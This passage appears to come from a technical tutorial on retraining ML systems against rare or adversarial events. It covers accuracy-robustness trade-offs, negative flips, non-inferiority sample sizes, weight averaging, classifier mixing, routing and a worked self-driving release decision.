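| 2 | 91.1% | 79.3% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 78.6% | 36.6% |
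| 8 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 43.1% |

If the developer expects attacks of up to 8 levels, all five versions are on the curve, and she has to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up. If she expects attacks of up to 2 levels, training at 4 or 8 is a mistake, because the version trained at 2 does better on both measures. If she had trained only at 8, she would have concluded that robustness requires giving up 11 points of ordinary accuracy, when giving up 4 was enough.

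Training against stronger attacks can lower a model's accuracy both on ordinary inputs and under the attacks it was trained to resist. In Lechner and colleagues' robot gesture-recognition task, raising ResNet-50's training limit from 4 to 8 levels cut its ordinary accuracy from 68.6% to 51.8% and its accuracy under attacks of up to 8 levels from 77.0% to 60.7%.

The developer should choose a version using one set of inputs and report its scores on another, because the best of ten versions probably scored highest partly by luck.

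### Counting what the update broke

Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right before an update and 820 after it. The gain of 20 could consist of 60 images that it newly gets right and 40 that it newly gets wrong. Researchers call these 40 cases negative flips. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, divide the number of negative flips by the size of the whole test set, which gives a rate of 4% in this example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the number of cases that the old version got right, here 800, which gives 5%. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret a published rate.

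*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) reports that the negative flip rate is often about as large as the gain in accuracy. Two networks with the same design and training data can have the same average error and still make different mistakes, because training is partly random. The title of the 2026 paper suggests that no single signal reliably predicts which of a language model's answers an update will break, so the developer has to run both versions and compare them case by case.

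A tester should also count the rare events that only the new version of a system fails to handle. Angioni and colleagues attacked the old and new versions of image classifiers separately and counted the images on which only the new version failed. Classifiers that were more robust overall still failed under some attacks that the older versions had resisted.

Comparing results by subgroup can reveal a pattern in the flips. Suppose a tenth of a car's trips are at night, and its failure rate on those trips doubles from 0.02% to 0.04%. If its daytime rate falls by a quarter, from 0.0089% to 0.0067%, its overall rate stays at 0.010%.

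*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) found something similar in methods for removing a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker has planted in a model. In one set of tests on CIFAR-100, overall accuracy on ordinary inputs rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points, but by the paper's measure the worst-affected classes lost 11 to 13 points. Chance probably explains part of that loss, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and classes singled out for their poor results will include some that did badly by chance. A developer who finds a bad subgroup this way should check it on new data.

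### How many trips the test needs

In the trip example from the opening section, retraining raised the ordinary failure rate from 0.010% to 0.012%. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, a tester needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent trips for each version. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

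The squared sum is 7.85, the bracket is 0.00022 and the squared difference is 0.0000000004. The result is about 4.3 million trips per version. Over that many trips, the tester would expect 432 failures from the old car and 518 from the new one. At ten minutes a trip, a hundred cars driving day and night would need about ten months for each version. Detecting a rise half as large, to 0.011%, would take 16.5 million trips.

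The trips also have to be independent. Driving the same 98 recorded scenes 44,000 times each gives 4.3 million runs but provides very little information about scenes outside the set.

### Showing that the loss is small enough

Suppose the developer can run only 100,000 trips per version. She has less than a one in ten chance of detecting the rise to 0.012%, so she'll probably find no significant difference. It would be wrong to report this as evidence that the update did no harm.

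A non-inferiority test requires the developer to show that any loss is smaller than a margin she chose beforehand. She calculates a 95% confidence interval for the rise in the failure rate, and the update passes only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.002 percentage points. If the old and new versions each fail 10 times in 100,000 trips, the upper end is 0.009 points, so the update doesn't pass even though the observed failure rates are identical. If the old version fails 400 times in 4 million trips and the new one fails 410 times in the same number, the upper end is 0.0016 points and the update passes.

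This test doesn't need far fewer trips. If the two versions are equally good, an 80% chance of passing requires about 3.9 million trips with each version. But a test with few trips now leads to a result of "not shown to be safe" instead of "no difference found".

Pairing reduces the number much more. The developer runs both versions on the same simulated trips, with the same traffic and weather, and ignores every trip on which they both succeed or both fail. Let b be the share of trips on which only the old version fails, and c the share on which only the new one does. The number of trips she needs is then about

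n = 7.85 × (b + c) / (c − b)².

If the new car repeats 80% of the old car's failures, b is 0.002% and c is 0.004%, and the test takes about 1.2 million trips, each driven by both cars. If it repeats all of them and adds some of its own, 390,000 trips are enough. If the cars have no failures in common, pairing does not shorten the test.

Pairing is simple for a language-model filter, since both versions can score the same stored conversations. It isn't possible on a public road, because the exact conditions of a trip can't be repeated. In simulation, log replay is unsuitable because the recorded traffic can't react to either car.

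### Testing on another generator's events

The developer should check the gain on rare events as carefully as the loss on ordinary ones. A car trained on one generator's cut-ins may learn patterns specific to that generator. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, for example, the cars performed best against the kind of attack they had trained on. The developer should therefore reserve a second generator for the final test, preferably one built from different recordings and with a different search method. If she uses its results to choose between versions, she needs a third generator for the final test.

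Hou and Liu ran a mild form of this test by attacking their networks at pixel limits not used in training. At a limit of 6, their own network scored 57.6%, compared with 54.5% for one trained only at 8. Because these attacks differed from the training attacks only in strength, the results are little evidence of how either network would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack, let alone a rare event that nobody designed.

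### Changing what the system trains on

The simplest way to limit a loss is to generate fewer events or make some of them milder. Hou and Liu compared a network that always trained at a limit of 8 with one whose training limit varied at random. Varying the limit raised ordinary accuracy from 84.1% to 87.6% and improved accuracy against every weaker attack they tried, but it lowered accuracy against the strongest attack from 43.1% to 39.2%.

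Their own method sets the share of unaltered images directly. With N attack strengths and a weight M, that share is M/(M + N), and the remaining images are divided equally among the attacks. With four strengths, a weight of 1 leaves 20% of the images unaltered and a weight of 4 leaves half. The weakness is that the developer mostly regains ordinary performance by giving up some protection. Any share of altered images above their real frequency also inflates predicted risk unless the developer corrects for the base rate.

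Replay adds recordings of ordinary use to the retraining data, so that the system trains on normal examples alongside rare events. Robust self-training does this with unlabelled photographs, and in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment it removed about two fifths of the loss in ordinary performance. Replay protects performance only on what the stored sample contains. If a harmless but unusual junction appears in 1 of 10,000 trips, a store of 10,000 randomly chosen trips has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Recordings also go out of date as roads and traffic change.

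### Staying close to the old system

Instead of showing the new system more ordinary examples, the developer can penalise it for departing from the old one's outputs. The method from *Positive-Congruent Training*, as Angioni and colleagues set it out, minimises

L(f(x), y) + λ × (α + β × c) × ½‖f(x) − f_old(x)‖²,

where L is the usual loss and f(x) and f_old(x) are the new and old systems' raw scores for each class. The number c is 1 if the old system was right about x and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, a departure counts six times as much where the old system was right. With α = 0, the new system is free to correct every old mistake.

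Angioni and colleagues adapted this to adversarial training. Their method pulls the new classifier towards the old one only on attacked images that the old one classifies correctly. It can also pull the new classifier towards an existing, more robust model on all images. They report better accuracy and robustness, with fewer negative flips of both kinds, than competing methods. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) describes a related approach that uses a normally trained model's outputs on unaltered images to guide the robust model.

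A penalty that is too strong stops the system from learning what the update was meant to teach. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) trains one classifier to imitate another on both unaltered and attacked images. Slightly more weight on the unaltered images raised ordinary accuracy and barely affected accuracy under attack, but a large weight lowered it substantially.

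Weight averaging needs no further training. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced the best-known version, called WiSE-FT, which blends each parameter of the original model with the same parameter of the retrained one:

blended parameter = (1 − α) × original + α × retrained.

The three-feature regression from the section on limited data shows why a blend can be a good compromise. The true weights were (0, 4, 1), the old fit was (0, 0, 1) and the new fit was (2, 2, 1). Averaging the two fits gives (1, 1, 1), which lowers the ordinary error from 4.04 to 1.09. But the prediction for the rare example, which should be 4, drops from 4 to 2. Half of the correction removes almost three quarters of the error because the error is squared. (The old fit's ordinary error was only 0.16, so the average is still almost seven times as bad in ordinary use.)

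A large network isn't linear, so a blend isn't guaranteed to perform well. In the 2021 experiments, the blends performed well because accuracy stayed high along the whole straight line between the original and retrained parameters. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the method to early and late versions of a model from the same training run. The early version gives more varied answers, while the late one is more often right on its first attempt. The blend was more likely than the late version to solve a competition mathematics problem within several attempts, and it was a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

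Merging models built for different purposes can reduce performance. *ReCatcher* (2025), a system for comparing two versions of a code-writing model, found that merging with general-purpose models such as Llama 2 made correctness worse by up to 18%. The developer has to test a merged model as a new system.

### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

A developer can also keep both systems and combine their answers. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, take a weighted average of the probabilities from a normally trained classifier and a robust one. Suppose the robust classifier has a weight of 0.6 and the correct answer is "truck":

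| | Accurate classifier: truck | Robust classifier: truck | Mixture: truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 98% | 45% | 66% |
| Attacked image | 1% | 90% | 54% |

The robust classifier mislabels the ordinary image, but its confidence is low, so the accurate classifier's prediction is used. When the image is attacked, the accurate classifier gives a wrong label with high confidence, but the robust classifier's confidence is high enough that its prediction is used instead.

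The condition for surviving an attack follows from the weights. Let α be the robust classifier's weight, and m its margin, the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and the next most likely one. At worst, the accurate classifier puts all its probability on a wrong answer, which takes 1 − α off the correct answer's lead. The mixture is therefore right whenever αm is greater than 1 − α, or

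m > (1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.6, the robust classifier needs a margin above 67 points. In the table its margin under attack is 80 points.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) improved the mixture by exaggerating the robust classifier's confidence when it is high and reducing it when it is low. The method has only three parameters and needs no retraining. On CIFAR-100, it raised ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points over the robust classifier alone and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.9. With the same two classifiers, an earlier method from *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) raised ordinary accuracy by 10.0 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.0. MixedNUTS removed 32% of the robust classifier's errors on ordinary inputs for CIFAR-100, 29% for CIFAR-10 and 12% for ImageNet.

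These results are fairly trustworthy because the team designed attacks specifically against the mixture. However, the system has to run two networks, which took at least 25% more computation than a leading robust classifier. It also relies on the robust classifier being confident when it is right. If that classifier recognises an attacked truck with a margin of only 20 points, the accurate classifier's wrong answer can outweigh its correct one.

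Averaging also works better for labels than for actions. If one driving system steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average of their commands would send the car straight into it.

### Routing rare cases elsewhere

A router avoids averaging by choosing one system for each input. It sends ordinary inputs to the ordinary system and suspected rare ones to a specialist system or a safe fallback, such as stopping the car or asking a person.

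Hou and Liu built something close to this inside a single network. A small added module adjusts the network's internal features according to the strength of attack that the user tells it to expect. On CIFAR-10, the results were good only with correct information:

| What the network is told | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacks up to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.9% | 11.7% |
| Attack of up to 8 | 87.4% | 45.2% |

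The network would need a perfect router to achieve both of its best published scores, 93.9% from the top row and 45.2% from the bottom row. If a real router caught 80% of attacks and the attacks it missed were typical, accuracy under attack would fall to about 38%. The router would have to catch 94% of attacks to match the plain network that always trained at a limit of 8. An attacker could also try to fool the router. Hou and Liu leave detecting unknown attacks to future work.

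In driving, SAGE-RL uses a form of routing during training, handing control to an expert when a risk score exceeds a threshold. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* describes the score, which combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with uncertainty about what will happen next. The threshold is lower in unfamiliar situations. For example, a risk score of 0.5 might leave the car in control on a familiar road with a threshold of 0.6, but trigger a handover on an unfamiliar one with a threshold of 0.3.

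The researchers tested the trained car without the expert on 100 held-out scenes from the Waymo dataset. It succeeded in 88.4% of ordinary scenes and 79.6% of adversarial ones, compared with 71.0% and 46.8% for a car that used standard reinforcement learning. It drove about 5% more slowly in ordinary traffic. The tests measured what the car learned from the handovers but didn't measure how well a fallback would work on the road. The risk estimate can also fail when the car needs it most, if its predictions are confident but wrong.

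In the trip example, suppose a router catches 70% of the rare events and sends them to a specialist that fails in 5% of them. The old system handles the rest and fails in 20% of them. The combined failure rate is 9.5%, almost twice the specialist's. If the router also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary trips, it will call the specialist unnecessarily about 14 times for each rare event it catches.

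The developer can set a limit on that harm. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lets a model decline questions that it can't answer from an image, and sets the threshold by how many previously correct answers would be lost. If the model originally answered 9,000 test questions correctly and the developer accepts a loss of 0.5%, the model may decline at most 45 of those questions. A strict limit may leave many rare cases undetected, and declining isn't always safe, since a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new hazard.

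### A release decision

The developer in the trip example now has two candidates, one trained with 10% generated events and the other with 30%. The original car and both candidates drive the same 4 million simulated ordinary trips, and are then tested on rare events from two generators, the one used in training and one held back. The results are invented, and the 30% version matches the retrained car in the opening example.

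| | Old car | 10% generated | 30% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 4 million ordinary trips | 400 | 420 | 480 |
| Old failures fixed | not applicable | 40 | 80 |
| New failures introduced | not applicable | 60 | 160 |
| Failure rate in rare events, training generator | 20% | 8% | 5% |
| Failure rate in rare events, held-out generator | 20% | 10% | 8% |

Before retraining, she set a non-inferiority margin of 0.002 percentage points, or 80 extra failures in 4 million trips. The 10% version has 20 extra failures, and the upper end of its confidence interval is about 40, so it passes. The 30% version does not pass because it has 80 extra failures and its interval extends to about 110.

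She then applies the weighted-risk formula, still counting a rare failure as ten ordinary ones. She uses the held-out results because they are the better guide to events the car hasn't practised. She needs only about 3,200 of these events per version to reliably distinguish a 10% failure rate from an 8% one. Her records suggest that the rare event happens once every 10,000 to 50,000 trips.

| Weighted failures per 10,000 trips | Old car | 10% generated | 30% generated |
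|---|---|---|---|
| Rare event in 1 of 10,000 trips | 3.00 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| Rare event in 1 of 50,000 trips | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.36 |

Both candidates perform better than the old car at either frequency. The 30% version outperforms the 10% version only if the event happens more often than about once in 13,000 trips, and even at once in 10,000 its advantage is tiny. Because the frequency is so uncertain, the 10% version is the better choice, and it's the only one that passed the ordinary test.

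Before releasing the car, she looks at its 60 new failures one by one, because the formula treats every ordinary failure as equally bad. If they are scattered scrapes, she releases it. If 45 of them are rear-end collisions caused by the car braking hard beside parked vans, she adds recordings of parked vans to the training data, retrains the car and tests it on ordinary trips she hasn't used before.
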